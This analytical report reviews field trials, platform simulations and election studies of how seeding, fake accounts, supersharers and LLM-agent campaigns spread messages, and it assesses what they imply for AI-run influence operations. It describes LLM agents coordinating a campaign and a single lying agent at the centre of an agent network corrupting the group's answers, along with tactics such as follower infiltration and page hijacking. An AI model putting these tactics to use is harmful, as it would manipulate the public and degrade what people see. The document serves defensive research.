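An even simpler approach is to ask residents who would be good at spreading news. Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2019) tried this in two Indian states in *Using Gossips to Spread Information*, using the term "gossips" for the people villagers named.

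It isn't obvious that villagers would know who is well placed, since in some of the same villages 47% of people couldn't even guess whether two other residents were friends. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that villagers could learn this as news about people passes from neighbour to neighbour, if everyone keeps a rough count of how often they hear something that came from each person. News from a well-placed person travels further, so people hear it more often. The researchers proved that if this goes on long enough, every listener's ranking comes to match the true ranking of how well placed each person is, even if nobody knows who is friends with whom.

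The first trial took place in 213 villages in Karnataka with an average of 197 households each. In each village, the researchers told three or five households, the seeds, about a free raffle for cash or a mobile phone, which anyone could enter by calling a number. The seeds were random households in a third of the villages, respected elders in another third, and gossips in the rest. On average, 8.1 households called from villages with random seeds, 6.9 from those with elders and 11.7 from those with gossips.

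The seemingly large difference between gossips and random households is well within what chance could produce (*p* = 0.19), because a few villages produced dozens of calls while most produced hardly any, and the median across villages was three. Some of the random seeds happened to be people whom their neighbours had named as gossips. Villages with at least one gossip among their seeds produced 3.8 more calls than villages with none, and the evidence for this difference was stronger (*p* = 0.04).

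The analysis excluded one village, which had 106 calls, because a seed there had put up posters. That was reasonable in a study of word of mouth, but the case is relevant to influence operations because it shows that one person with a means of broadcasting can outdo a village's whole gossip network.

Whether a village had three seeds or five made no significant difference to the number of calls, but the trial was too noisy to show that the number of seeds doesn't matter. If calls had risen in proportion to seeds, villages with five would have had about 4.7 more calls than villages with three. Calls varied so much that the standard error of that difference was about 2.1, so the trial had little better than an even chance of detecting it.

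In the second trial, Banerjee and colleagues asked six people in each of 521 villages in Haryana to tell others about monthly vaccination camps, and sent each of them two reminders a month for a year. When the six were chosen at random, an average of 18.1 children got at least one vaccine at each camp. When they were gossips, the average was 4.9 higher, or 27% (the abstract gives 22%), a difference on the edge of statistical significance (*p* = 0.05). The difference stayed about the same size all year.

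In other villages the researchers asked whom people trusted, or who was both trusted and good at spreading news. Those seeds brought in about 2 extra children per camp, which was not statistically distinguishable from either no effect or the gossips' result. The trial therefore doesn't show that trusted people were worse, but choosing them didn't work better than choosing talkative people, even for a message about children's health.

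In some of the same villages, the researchers also texted reminders to families on a government list of those who had brought a child to a camp before. They texted a random third or two-thirds of the listed families, an average of 34 or 68. The texts had no detectable effect, and doubling the number of families didn't help. Banerjee and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that enough random seeds can replace well-chosen ones.

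I would expect a defender of the theorem to be unmoved by this.

The theorem assumes that seeds have taken up the message, but the texts went to parents who had already been to a camp, told them which vaccine their own child needed next, and didn't ask them to tell anyone. The gossips had agreed in person to act as ambassadors, and got phone calls as well as texts. The two groups therefore differed in what the researchers asked them to do as well as in their network position. The null result for texts may be more relevant to AI campaigns than the result for gossips, because unsolicited messages to many people are the cheapest thing for an operator to automate.

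Banerjee, Breza and colleagues (2018), in *When Less is More*, also found that telling more people can backfire. In 2016 the Indian government abruptly withdrew most of the country's banknotes and set confusing rules for exchanging them. Villagers learned considerably more from one another when the researchers explained the rules to several gossips than when the researchers told everybody. The researchers think this happens when people need to ask questions to understand something, because asking may look foolish if everyone has received the same leaflet.

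### Reweighting older experiments

Trials like these are expensive, and most are too small to compare methods precisely. Chin and colleagues found a way to learn about friendship nomination from experiments that only ever used random seeds. Their method works for what they call stochastic seeding, which means any way of choosing seeds that involves a lottery:

1. Take a village where the researchers drew the seeds at random.
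2. Work out how likely nomination would have been to pick exactly the same people.
3. Divide that by the chance of picking them at random. The result is the village's weight.
4. Compare the weighted average outcome over all villages with the ordinary average.

A village counts three times if nomination would have been three times as likely as random choice to pick its seeds. It counts zero if nomination could never have picked them, because one of them is someone nobody named as a friend.

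They applied this to an experiment that promoted crop insurance in 150 Chinese villages, where an average of 45% of households bought it. They estimated that nomination would have lowered this by 4.4 points, and the more cautious of their two confidence intervals ran from a 9.1-point decrease to a 0.9-point increase. They also applied it to an anti-bullying programme in 28 New Jersey middle schools, which had an average of 15 reported conflicts per 100 students. They estimated that nomination would have led to 10 more conflicts per 100 students, with a cautious interval of 1 to 15 more.

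These estimates are too weak to show that nomination does harm. Nomination couldn't have produced the seeds in 67 of the 150 villages, and the rest were weighted so unevenly that the estimate was about as precise as one from 28 villages. The school result is even less reliable because a single school seems to account for about two-thirds of the weighted average, judging from the weights that Chin and colleagues report. In both cases, a test designed for small samples gave only weak evidence that the choice of seeds mattered at all (*p* of 0.10 and 0.08). The estimates do show that the gain in the first Honduran trial can't be assumed to hold elsewhere.

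Chin and colleagues suggest several reasons why nomination might fail. Researchers may ask about the wrong ties, since people may not take advice about insurance from the friends they spend Sundays with. Popular people may be harder to persuade. And if a behaviour spreads because people talk about it, the useful seeds are those who talk to many others, and they may not be the people whom many others name. Villagers in Karnataka and Haryana were asked to name people who spread information, which could be why asking for gossips worked better than asking for friends.

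### From villages to AI campaigns

Taken at face value, the trials suggest that good placement helps modestly. Well-chosen seeds produced 12% more vitamin redemptions and 27% more vaccinated children than random seeds, but made no difference for chlorine. An operator who could easily recruit a quarter more seeds might do about as well without targeting, as long as extra seeds keep bringing in more people. Extra seeds seem to have done this in the larger Honduran trial, at least for practices. But there are good reasons to doubt that any of these numbers apply to a campaign run by AI agents.

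The seeds were neighbours whom people had known for years and would meet again, and people could see whether they used the product themselves. A new fake account has none of these advantages. Trusted seeds did no better than gossips, but that doesn't show that a stranger would do as well, because both groups were neighbours. The trials are a better guide to campaigns that win over real people, such as the moderator of a local group or a well-liked shopkeeper, who then pass the message on in good faith. Even then, the seeds in the trials knew who was asking and why, and about 18% of those in Haryana refused.

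Lee and colleagues did find reinforcement across a whole country, but between people who were real friends too, sharing a real coupon.

The messages were also true, and mostly useful. A Malawian farmer who doubted the advice about pits could look at a neighbour's maize. A false claim lacks that kind of evidence, and someone in the group may know it is false, which would make it spread less well than the behaviours in these trials. But digging pits is hard work and repeating a rumour takes almost no effort, so a rumour may spread more like news of the raffle than like pit planting. It isn't clear which effect is stronger, and it would be unethical to test this by planting harmful lies in villages.

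Finally, the networks were small and closed. The villages in the larger Honduran trial had between 41 and 509 adolescents and adults, and seeding 5% of households meant visiting about three homes. In a city with 400,000 households, the same share would be 20,000 homes. The researchers chose isolated villages to keep the groups separate, so they learned a lot about how things spread within a community but nothing about how they spread between communities. A neighbourhood chat or a parish Facebook group is about the size of one of these villages, but far less closed.

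## Simulated platforms with fake accounts

Researchers have built simulated platforms to study false messages and larger networks, which the village trials could not cover. On these platforms, they can add fake accounts, change who follows them and rerun the simulation. They can separate the effect of the number of accounts from that of their placement only if they vary one while holding the other fixed, and few have done so.

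### A small Twitter

In *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics*, Truong, Lou and colleagues (2024) started from real Twitter data from June 2017. They took accounts that had shared at least ten links to news sites, including at least one site that fact-checkers rate as low quality, and kept the most tightly connected part of that network. This left 10,006 accounts in two political clusters. Each account followed about 180 others on average, and a few had far more followers than the rest. The researchers then added about 500 fake accounts, 5% of the number of real ones, based on a rough estimate of how common bots are on Twitter.

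The simulation follows a few rules:

1. Whenever an account is active, it has an even chance of posting something new or resharing a message from its feed.
2. The message then appears in the feeds of everyone who follows that account.
3. Each feed holds only the 15 most recent messages, so new ones push old ones out.
4. An account that reshares picks from its feed at random, but the odds favour some messages. A message's chance is proportional to its appeal, multiplied by the number of times the account's friends have shared it, multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the message gets older.
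5. The simulation stops when the average quality of the messages in real users' feeds settles down.

Quality and appeal are both numbers between 0 and 1. Quality stands for things like accuracy, and appeal for whatever makes people want to share a message. A message with an appeal of 0.6 that one friend has shared is as likely to be reshared as an equally old message with an appeal of 0.2 that three friends have shared. Real users' messages have an average quality of 0.9 and an average appeal of about 0.17, with no relation between the two. Fake accounts always post messages of quality 0.

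Three settings control the fake accounts. Infiltration is the chance that a given real user follows a given fake account. Deception is the share of fake accounts' messages that have the maximum appeal of 1. Such a message is about six times as likely to spread as a typical real one. Flooding is the number of times a fake account shares each message, up to 64, to make it look popular.

An infiltration of 10% with 500 fake accounts means that practically everyone follows about 50 of them, not that 10% of users follow a fake account.

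| Infiltration | Real followers per fake account | Fake accounts followed by an average user | Users who follow at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 1% | 100 | 5 | 99% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 50 | Practically all |

### Followers matter more than posts

At 10% infiltration, the average quality of the messages real users saw fell to less than half of its level without fake accounts. Flooding and deception did less damage. With infiltration at 1%, sharing every message 64 times reduced quality to just under 70%, and giving every fake message the maximum appeal reduced it to about 70%. All three tactics together, at their highest settings, reduced it to 30%.

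Ten times as many followers did more harm than 64 times as many shares. This limits operators whose main advantage is producing text easily, since a language model can write more posts but can't make anyone follow the account.

Real users probably spread many of the fake accounts' messages. At 10% infiltration, fake accounts made up about 22% of the accounts an average user followed (50 out of 230). But for quality to fall as far as it did, more than half of the messages in an average feed must have originated with fake accounts. If all accounts were equally active, most of the difference probably came from real users resharing those messages.

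The simulation also counted each message's views, meaning the number of users who had it in their feed while they were active. Outside researchers can rarely see this on a real platform. Views outnumbered reshares by roughly ten to one. A tenfold increase in reshares went with about 6.3 times as many views for fake accounts' messages and about 3.6 times as many for real users' messages.

Truong and colleagues did not vary the number of fake accounts, but they point out that, in their model, adding fake accounts has the same effect on quality as raising infiltration. An operator with 500 accounts that have 1,000 followers each does as much damage as one with 5,000 accounts that have 100 followers each, because in both cases the average user follows 50 fakes. The damage therefore depends on the product of the first two factors in the accounting formula, accounts and real people reached per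 account. If the model is right, a platform can't estimate the damage from the number of fake accounts alone. It also needs to know how many real people each one reaches.

### Seeking out popular users

Truong and colleagues also tested the effect of fake accounts targeting particular users. They made each real user's chance of following a fake account proportional to that user's own number of followers, while keeping the average number of followers per fake account the same. This did less harm than choosing followers at random. Targeting only liberals, only conservatives, or people who shared a lot of misinformation also did less harm. These results are for 10% infiltration, but at lower levels they found no significant change from targeting.

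The main reason is that a feed holds only 15 messages. Once a popular user's feed is full of fake messages, further fake accounts add nothing to it, and less popular users have not been targeted. As a rough calculation that ignores resharing, suppose two users each follow 180 real accounts and 50 fake ones, so fake accounts supply about 22% of what each sees. If one instead follows 95 fake accounts and the other follows 5, the shares become 35% and 3%, and the average drops to 19%.

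Popular users in this network also tended to follow many accounts, which dilutes each fake account further. If the first user follows 900 real accounts, moving 45 fake accounts from the second user to the first cuts the average share from 13.5% to 6%. The popular user's reshares reach more people, but in the simulation this did not make up for the loss.

People sometimes cite a more specific result from this project, that quality drops abruptly once infiltration reaches 1%, meaning that real users follow 1% of the fake accounts. It comes from an early draft, *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* (Lou, Flammini and Menczer, 2019), which simulated an artificial network. In that simulation, targeting popular users was slightly more harmful than random targeting below 1% and less harmful above it. The published article contains no such threshold. By then the researchers had switched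 to the real Twitter network and changed how they assigned appeal to messages, and it isn't clear which change removed the threshold. The 1% figure is therefore best treated as a result of the draft's assumptions.

In the draft, when infiltration was low and users mostly reshared and seldom posted anything new, targeting popular users did noticeably more harm. It made little difference when three-quarters of activity was new posts, which Lou and colleagues considered more realistic. A popular follower is valuable to an operator mainly because of the posts that person reshares.

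Low infiltration is probably the relevant case for most campaigns. On a platform with 100 million users, 10% infiltration would mean that every fake account had 10 million followers. Even within one community of 10,000 people, each fake account would need 1,000 of them as followers.

The comparison also assumes that a popular user is as easy to win over as an obscure one, and that the operator wants to do as much damage as possible across the whole community. An operator who wants to reach only one political side would still benefit from targeting it, because the targeted users did end up with worse feeds while other users did not. Truong and colleagues say that more work is needed on attackers with limited resources. I expect placement to matter most for these attackers, because they can't fill anyone's feed.

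The finding resembles the theorem on random seeds, in which choosing popular seeds wastes effort because they reach the same people. Here, though, the cause is the limited room in each feed.

### Quality is not belief

The model measures the quality of the messages that circulate. It does not simulate beliefs, votes or changes of mind, and the researchers say they did not study whether fake accounts could persuade a community to adopt an opinion. A halving of quality means that more than half of the messages in people's feeds are worthless, which is a serious problem for a platform, but many readers may scroll past them. Part of the result is also true by definition, because the model assigns a quality of 0 to everything a fake account posts, even a harmless picture meant to attract followers.

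The model also leaves out things that could favour either side. Users never unfollow or block anyone, which helps the fake accounts. Feeds contain only what friends have shared, whereas large platforms increasingly recommend posts from strangers, which might let a fake account reach people without gaining followers. The model uses simple contagion, so it can't be used to test whether several fake accounts around one person would persuade them where one would fail. Its users are also unusually susceptible, since the researchers included only people who had already shared a low-quality source.

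The model reproduces some patterns in real data. In the 2019 draft, low-quality messages spread about as widely as good ones when infiltration and deception were low, which matched data on news articles from Facebook and Twitter. At higher levels, low-quality messages spread more widely than good ones, which matched a well-known study of false news on Twitter. These matches are weak evidence for the model because they required different settings. Without fake accounts, the model could not match the first pattern, and the group had retracted an earlier paper on that question after finding an error in the analysis. Fake accounts are therefore a possible explanation for how false news spreads, but other explanations, such as novelty, could also fit.

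### Campaigns run by language models

The users in that model choose what to share by a formula. Newer simulations use language models, which read posts, write replies and decide what to do next, so researchers can study how the members of a campaign work together.

Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, simulated a platform with 50 agents. Ten ran a campaign to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter accounts from the 2020 US election. Half of these users already leaned towards the campaign's side. The researchers ran three 50-round simulations for each of three conditions. In the first, the campaign agents knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they met every five rounds to review results and agree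 on a strategy.

| | Knew the goal | Knew their teammates | Planned together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign agents' reshares that went to teammates' posts | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Overlap in what campaign agents reshared (0 to 1) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Ordinary agents' reshares per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Ordinary agents' comments per campaign post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

Agents that knew their teammates boosted one another almost as much as agents that planned together. If this holds outside the simulation, an operator doesn't need a central planner that a defender could find and shut down. Boosting rose only modestly, though, because campaign agents that couldn't identify their teammates already gave them 82% of their reshares, compared with the 18% teammates would have received if reshares were spread evenly over the other 49 agents. Presumably the shared hashtag was enough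 for them to recognise one another's posts.

The main text stresses that agents received no guidelines on how to coordinate. But according to the appendix, the prompt for the second condition added "explicit instructions for coordination" to the prompt for the first. So some of the increase may have occurred because agents were told to cooperate, not just because they knew whom to cooperate with.

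Coordination brought in more ordinary agents. With the campaign still at ten agents, reshares per campaign post rose by 36% when the agents knew their teammates and by 59% when they planned together. If reshares grow in proportion to the number of agents, planning together had about the same effect on reshares as adding six agents. But the campaign's audience did not become more diverse.

Orlando and colleagues varied neither the number of campaign agents nor their placement. Their set-up would have been a poor test of placement anyway, because each agent could receive up to 100 recommended posts per round, half of them chosen at random from accounts it didn't follow. In a population of 50, nearly every agent could see posts from nearly every other agent, so the campaign didn't have to compete for attention. Campaign agents also made up a fifth of the population, which is unrealistic for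 a whole platform. Orlando and colleagues list the small scale, the three runs per condition and the use of a single language model, Llama 3.3 70B, among the limitations.

The ordinary agents also took up the campaign's hashtag a little too easily to be realistic. More than 80% of those who leaned towards the campaign used the hashtag after seeing ten or fewer campaign posts that contained it. Agents on the other side needed more exposures, though the researchers note that using a hashtag is not the same as agreeing with it. An agent risks nothing by sharing a post, whereas a real person might worry about what friends will think.

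*Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) is another simulation with language models, and it tests more directly whether many sources are better than one. It compared distributed sources with others at matched exposure. The agents' wording converged under the influence of their feeds, but spreading messages over several sources had no reliable advantage. This fits the view that reach matters and the number of accounts doesn't. It is hard to reconcile with the earlier simulation in which AI agents adopted a claim only when it was reinforced, though both simulations tested language models rather than people.

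### A campaign with a thousand agents

The largest of these simulations is *IO Factory*. In its main experiments, 1,000 campaign agents tried to influence 10,000 simulated civilians over ten phases, from studying the audience to adjusting the message. The researchers ran each campaign 13 times and compared each run with one that had the same civilians but no campaign. They also ran one simulation with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 campaign agents, but only to check that the software works at that size.

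The campaigns moved opinions, measured on a scale from 0 to 10, in the intended direction. Support for eating insects rose by 0.132 points more than it did without the campaign, and trust in Russia by 0.130. In a separate campaign, trust in public institutions fell by 0.336. About half of the civilians had some recorded interaction with a campaign agent. All three effects were highly statistically significant, which shows that the simulation produces them reliably, but not that its civilians behave like people.

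Whether a civilian's opinion changes depends on a formula that the researchers chose. Each time a civilian sees a relevant post, the change is

persuasiveness × trust in the source × the civilian's susceptibility × a repetition weight × a fixed rate × direction × confidence.

A language model judge supplies the persuasiveness, direction and confidence. The repetition weight shrinks each time the same civilian sees the same post again, but a different post with the same claim counts in full. There is no adoption threshold, and it doesn't matter whether a civilian's friends agree. So a test of whether more agents have more influence in this version of *IO Factory* would show that they do, as long as the extra agents reached people with new posts, because the formula assumes it.

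The experiments always used 1,000 campaign agents and did not compare different placements. The software could vary both, since the follower network and the rules for recommending posts are adjustable, and the researchers suggest varying the network in future work. They say their results do not estimate real-world persuasion.

The share of posts about a topic was a poor guide to how far opinion had moved, even though the researchers could see everything in the simulation. The campaigns on Russia and on eating insects changed opinion by almost the same amount, but at the end 2.9% of the civilians' posts were about Russia and only 1.0% were about eating insects.

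Simulations like these could be evidence about people if they predicted results that the researchers did not build in. For example, someone could run Centola's health forum experiment with simulated participants and check whether registrations spread further in clustered networks, and by how much. A simulation that passed several such tests would deserve some trust on questions that nobody can test on people. Until then, the choice of model alone could change the answer, as it did in the naming game. *IO Factory* also reports preliminary runs with Qwen and GLM models, which showed signs that the campaign's messages differ from model to model.

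### One wrong agent in the middle

AI agents increasingly work in groups, reading one another's messages before they answer a question or make a decision. Researchers can therefore simulate a group to study the agents themselves, rather than as a stand-in for people. In *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how much influence each agent in a group has. They treat this influence as depending on the agent's position and on how narrowly the others focus their attention.

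They give each agent *i* a score for every source *j* it can hear:

*s*ᵢⱼ = (how much *i* is exposed to *j*) × (the standing of *j* in the network).

A source has high standing if many agents listen to it, especially agents that others listen to. The influence of *j* on *i* is then *s*ᵢⱼ^(1/β) divided by the sum of the same term for all of *i*'s sources. β sets how widely an agent spreads its attention. Suppose an agent hears three sources with scores of 4, 2 and 2. If β is 1, they get 50%, 25% and 25% of its attention. If β is 10, each gets about a third. If β is 0.1, the first gets 99.8%.

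In the experiments, each agent saw messages from just enough of its top sources to cover 90% of its attention. In the example, an agent with β = 0.1 would read only the first source.

Liu and colleagues proved that if attention is narrow enough and nearly everyone's top source is the same agent, the group's answer reflects at most eight independent opinions, however large the group is. Wide attention helps, but it weights all opinions equally only if every agent has the same number of connections. If 23 agents are connected only to a 24th in the centre, their formula gives about 3.8 independent opinions even with the widest attention. Adding more agents around the edge barely helps, because the centre still carries half of the weight.

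In one experiment, agents worked on puzzles in which each agent held a different clue and the group had to combine them. One agent at the centre of the network was given a wrong answer and made to ignore everyone else.

| Agents in the group | Correct answers, narrow attention | Correct answers, wide attention |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8% | 73% |
| 16 | 8% | 63% |
| 24 | 5% | 77% |

The wrong agent was 12.5% of the smallest group and 4% of the largest, and did about as much damage in both, so this set-up showed no sign of a critical mass. In groups of eight with wide attention, the wrong agent did no damage compared with groups without it, which got 72% right. The same agent in the same position therefore did severe damage or none, depending on how many other messages its neighbours read.

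This is a strong result about position, but the design made it likely. With narrow attention, the other agents' clues never appeared in an agent's prompt, so no agent could have solved the puzzle by reasoning better. Liu and colleagues also always used a single wrong agent, placed in the centre. They varied the size of the group, and so the wrong agent's share of it, but didn't compare several wrong agents at the edge with one in the centre. All the agents in these puzzles ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. The collapse under narrow attention also occurred with Llama 3.1 8B, but stronger models might rely less on a source that never gives reasons.

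Liu and colleagues varied placement directly in a different task, where agents had to choose colours that differed from their neighbours' colours. Two agents ran on a stronger model than the rest. When these two sat in the best-connected positions rather than at the edge, groups of 8 had 1.5 fewer colour conflicts and groups of 50 had 10.6 fewer. In networks without strong hubs, the advantage of central placement was small or reversed. In a coding task where each agent's work was scored separately, the effect changed direction between repeats, which they report as a negative result.

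The wrong agent also had little effect in a debate where every agent could work out the answer for itself. Groups got 30% right with narrow attention and 37% with wide attention, a much smaller gap than in the puzzles. An agent at the centre seems to be most dangerous when the others depend on it for information.

*Mass Manipulation in Simulated Social Networks* (2026) describes a similar defence against a single influential agent. Over 100 simulations for each condition and type of network, ordinary agents became far more resistant when they chose conversation topics at random. In networks with mostly local ties and a few long ones, protection grew with the share of agents that did this, and those agents benefited immediately.

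Liu and colleagues tried a remedy that works on attention instead. Each source has a penalty that rises when it takes up more than its share of the group's attention, and a higher penalty reduces its weight with every reader. With narrow attention, this raised the share of correct answers in groups of 24 from 5% to 62%. In a game where the wrong agent was a hidden culprit accusing someone else, the remedy helped less as groups grew, and the share of correct answers fell from 55% with 6 agents to 24% with 16. The remedy doesn't require identifying or counting the lying agents, but it also reduces the influence of a central agent that is right.

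## Who saw and who spread false content in 2016 and 2020

The builders of the simulated platforms had to decide who would follow a fake account and what those followers would do next. Two teams have measured parts of this in real people by matching them to their Twitter accounts. One studied what people could see during the 2016 US election, and the other what people shared during the 2020 election.

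### Russian posts in 1,496 feeds

*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) studied 1,496 Americans who had given a polling company their Twitter account names. The company surveyed them in April 2016 and again just before the election, then asked afterwards how they had voted. The researchers collected everything posted in the eight months before the election by the accounts these people followed, about 1.2 billion posts. They then searched for posts from accounts that Twitter had since identified as the Internet Research Agency's.

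About 63% of the respondents had at least one Russian post in their feeds. The same share of the 51 million Americans on Twitter would be 32 million people. But the posts were distributed very unevenly. I calculated the per-person figures below from the roughly 676,000 Russian posts in the feeds.

| Respondents | Share of Russian posts | Posts per person in eight months | Posts per person per day |
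|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% (about 15 people) | 70% | 31,600 | 140 |
| Next 9% (about 135 people) | 28% | 1,400 | 6 |
| Other 90% (about 1,350 people) | 2% | 10 | 0.04 |

Exposure to news and political posts on Twitter was also uneven, but less so. The top 1% of respondents received 24% of the posts from national news media and 37% of those from politicians.

These are posts people could have seen, and the average feed received far more than anyone reads, about 3,500 a day. About one in 1,800 was Russian. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained 4 Russian posts a day, 35 from politicians and 106 from national news media.

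Only about 3.4% of Americans on Twitter followed the Russian accounts. Ordinary users retweeted the posts to their own followers, and by election day these retweets accounted for 75–80% of the exposure. Just 1% of the Russian accounts supplied 89% of the Russian posts in people's feeds, so deleting the other 99% would have removed only 11% of the exposure.

### No detectable change in votes

People who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents. Most of these Republicans were going to vote for Trump anyway.

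Eady and colleagues compared each person's answers before and after the campaign on eight policy issues, ideology, how far apart the two candidates seemed, and which one they preferred. People with more Russian posts in their feeds did not change in any consistent direction. For the vote, the estimate was a 0.18-point fall in support for Trump, with a 90% interval from a 1.15-point fall to a 0.78-point rise.

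The top of that interval, 0.78%, applies only to Twitter users, who were about a fifth of American adults. If they voted at the same rate as everyone else, a net 0.78% of them switching from Clinton to Trump would have changed the margin between the candidates by about 0.3 points, which is less than the 0.77 points by which Trump won Wisconsin.

The results on policy issues don't rule out small effects. For all but one of 18 outcomes, the researchers could rule out only associations larger than 0.2 standard deviations. They also cite field experiments in which targeted issue ads moved opinions by about 0.01 standard deviations, and their test would have missed an effect ten times that size.

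The sample is also too small to detect rare effects. About 940 respondents had a Russian post in their feeds. If the posts had changed 0.1% of them, the rate in the invented campaign at the start of this report, that would have been one person in the survey and 32,000 across the country. The estimates also depend heavily on the roughly 15 most exposed people. If the posts had made one of them switch sides, that would have been a large effect on this group, but nobody could have distinguished it from an ordinary change of mind.

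Two earlier studies point the other way. Reason (2019) described a study in which every 25,000 retweets of the agency's accounts were associated with a 1% rise for Trump in the polls. The researchers acknowledged the limits of such a correlation, and people may have retweeted more when Trump was doing well. Almond, Du and Vogel (2022) had a better design, using the 35% drop in the agency's activity on Russian holidays. Columbia SIPA (2022), where they worked, reported that betting odds on the Republicans were at their lowest on those days.

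The holiday comparison is more convincing than the polls because Russian holidays have nothing to do with American news. But betting odds measure what gamblers expect, and a campaign contains few Russian holidays, so some unrelated bad days for Trump could produce the same pattern. I give more weight to the survey because it followed actual voters, though it can't rule out a small effect.

### The supersharers of 2020

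Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024) studied sharing instead of exposure in *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*. They used a panel that matched American voter records to Twitter accounts when a full name was unique in its city or state, and 664,391 of the matched voters were active on Twitter around the 2020 election.

The researchers counted a post as fake news if it was political and linked to an outlet that lacks the editorial standards of real news organisations, so not every story was necessarily false. When they checked 50 such posts by hand, they found that fact-checkers had debunked the main claim in 17, compared with one in a sample of 50 posts linking to other outlets.

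In the panel, 2,107 people, or 0.3% of members, posted 80% of the links to fake news. The panel covers only about 3% of adult American Twitter users, so if it is typical, there were around 70,000 of these "supersharers" among them. A press release, AAAS's *Studied on social media*, comes close to crediting the 2,107 people with 80% of all the fake news on Twitter, which is a misreading.

Their average age was 58, and 59% were women. About 38% were registered Republicans, compared with 14% of the whole panel. The article's figure for Republicans is 64%, presumably because it leaves out people with no recorded party. The group was overrepresented in Florida, Arizona and Texas.

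Earlier research had suggested that supersharers used software to post for them, but Baribi-Bartov and colleagues found no sign that this was widespread. At most about 7% of the supersharers were bots, and supersharers posted at much the same times of day as other people. They mostly retweeted, persistently and by hand. Retweets made up three-quarters of the average supersharer's posts, compared with a third of the average panel member's.

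Software could easily copy that, but it would not automatically get the same audience. The median supersharer had 1,148 followers, compared with 163 for the panel. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues report in the article's supplement that adding up the followers of each supersharer's followers gave a median of about 380,000, or 42 times the panel's figure.

About 5.2% of the panel followed at least one of its 2,107 supersharers. That must understate the reach of supersharers in general, since it leaves out those outside the panel. Among the tenth of the panel whose feeds contained the most fake news, 22% followed at least one of the 2,107.

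For the average follower of a supersharer, 4.1% of the political news in their feed linked to fake news outlets, against 1.7% for the average panel member. Supersharers supplied about a quarter of their followers' fake news, so without them the share would still have been around 3%. They were the sole source for only 11% of followers. Most followers would still have seen fake news from other people they had chosen to follow.

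### Why concentration is weaker evidence than it looks

In both studies, a few accounts or people spread most of the false content, and the rest could have stopped without making much difference. Placement therefore seems to matter more than numbers, but an operator can exploit this only by knowing in advance which positions will work.

The Russian agency may not have known in advance which of its accounts would become popular. If each account had a 1% chance of becoming popular and nobody could predict which ones would, a few accounts would supply nearly all of the exposure, as in 2016, but the operator's best strategy would be to run as many as possible. The chance of at least one account becoming popular would be less than 10% with ten accounts and about 95% with 300. It is unclear from the 2016 data whether the agency's popular accounts succeeded through luck or skilful placement.

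The supersharers were more predictable. The researchers estimated that if Twitter had suspended the 1,639 people who shared 80% of the panel's fake news in August 2020, the panel would have shared 67% less fake news from September to November. People who spread a lot of fake news in one month will probably do so in the next, so a platform can find them, and so could an operator who wanted them to pass something on.

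Twitter had suspended 23% of the supersharers by December 2021, but most of those suspensions came in January 2021, after the 2020 election.

An account placed among people who already agree with it may change few minds. Bovet and Makse (2019), in *Influence of fake news in Twitter during the 2016 US presidential election*, analysed 171 million tweets and found that Trump supporters' activity influenced the leading spreaders of fake news, while the leading spreaders of centrist and left-leaning news influenced Clinton supporters. If the same holds for supersharers, an operator who won one over would gain a prominent account, but its influence would depend on what its audience already wants to hear.

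Baribi-Bartov and colleagues didn't measure what the supersharers did to their followers' beliefs or votes. The near-zero result can't be carried over to 2020 because it comes from the 2016 election and a different set of posts. Still, both audiences leaned Republican, and people in both had mostly chosen the accounts that brought them the content.

### What people actually saw on Facebook and Instagram

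*How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (Appel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication, and it uses better exposure data, drawn from Meta's records of posts that had appeared on people's screens. It covers 49 networks of deceptive accounts that Meta had removed. Thirteen had strategic aims such as influencing politics, and 36 were after money and used politics to attract clicks. Some of the researchers work for Meta, which also decided which accounts belonged to which network.

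The networks reached 37 million American adults on Facebook, about 15% of its US users, and 3 million on Instagram. Three of the 49 networks reached nearly 80% of the 37 million.

Each network ran between 2 and 676 accounts on Facebook. One of the three with the largest reach was a group from Kosovo that used a hijacked comedy page and six fake accounts. It reached about 10.5 million people, or 1.5 million per account, compared with an average of about 9,000 per account across all the networks. The group didn't need to build an audience because the page already had one. This is the clearest case in these studies of placement mattering more than the number of accounts, although one success doesn't show how often hijacking a page works.

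Rally Forge, an American marketing firm working for the conservative group Turning Point USA, ran the largest network. It reached 13.4 million people on Facebook, but only 1.3 million of them saw a post directly from one of its accounts. Most of the rest saw its posts because unconnected users had reshared them. The firm also spent about $1.15 million on Facebook ads. A network linked to the Internet Research Agency reached only about 15,500 Facebook users in 2020.

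Views were less concentrated on Facebook than on Twitter in 2016, with 1% of Facebook users accounting for 55% of views. About 6% of the people who saw the networks' posts reshared them, or about 2 million people. Appel and colleagues couldn't tell whether the networks had sought out users with large followings or had been lucky, which is also unknown for the Russian accounts. On Instagram, where resharing works differently, one network reached 95% of the viewers, almost entirely through its own accounts.

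The audience was again older and more conservative than average. Even for people who saw any of these posts, the posts made up an average of 0.3% of the political content they viewed on Facebook in the weeks before the election.

The study is inconclusive about effects. Only two networks, both run for money, had reached enough of the survey participants to analyse. People who had seen their posts were worse at telling true claims from false ones, but most of that difference disappeared once the researchers compared them with similar people who hadn't. Appel and colleagues warn against concluding that the posts had no effect, because unmeasured differences between the groups could easily have hidden a real effect or created a false one.

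### Effects outside these counts

People also see false content outside Twitter. Moore, Dahlke and Hancock (2023), in *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2020 US election*, tracked the web browsing of 1,151 Americans and estimated that 26% of the population visited an untrustworthy site in 2020, down from 44% in 2016. The 2020 share is far larger than the share who followed a supersharer, but it includes people who visited only once.

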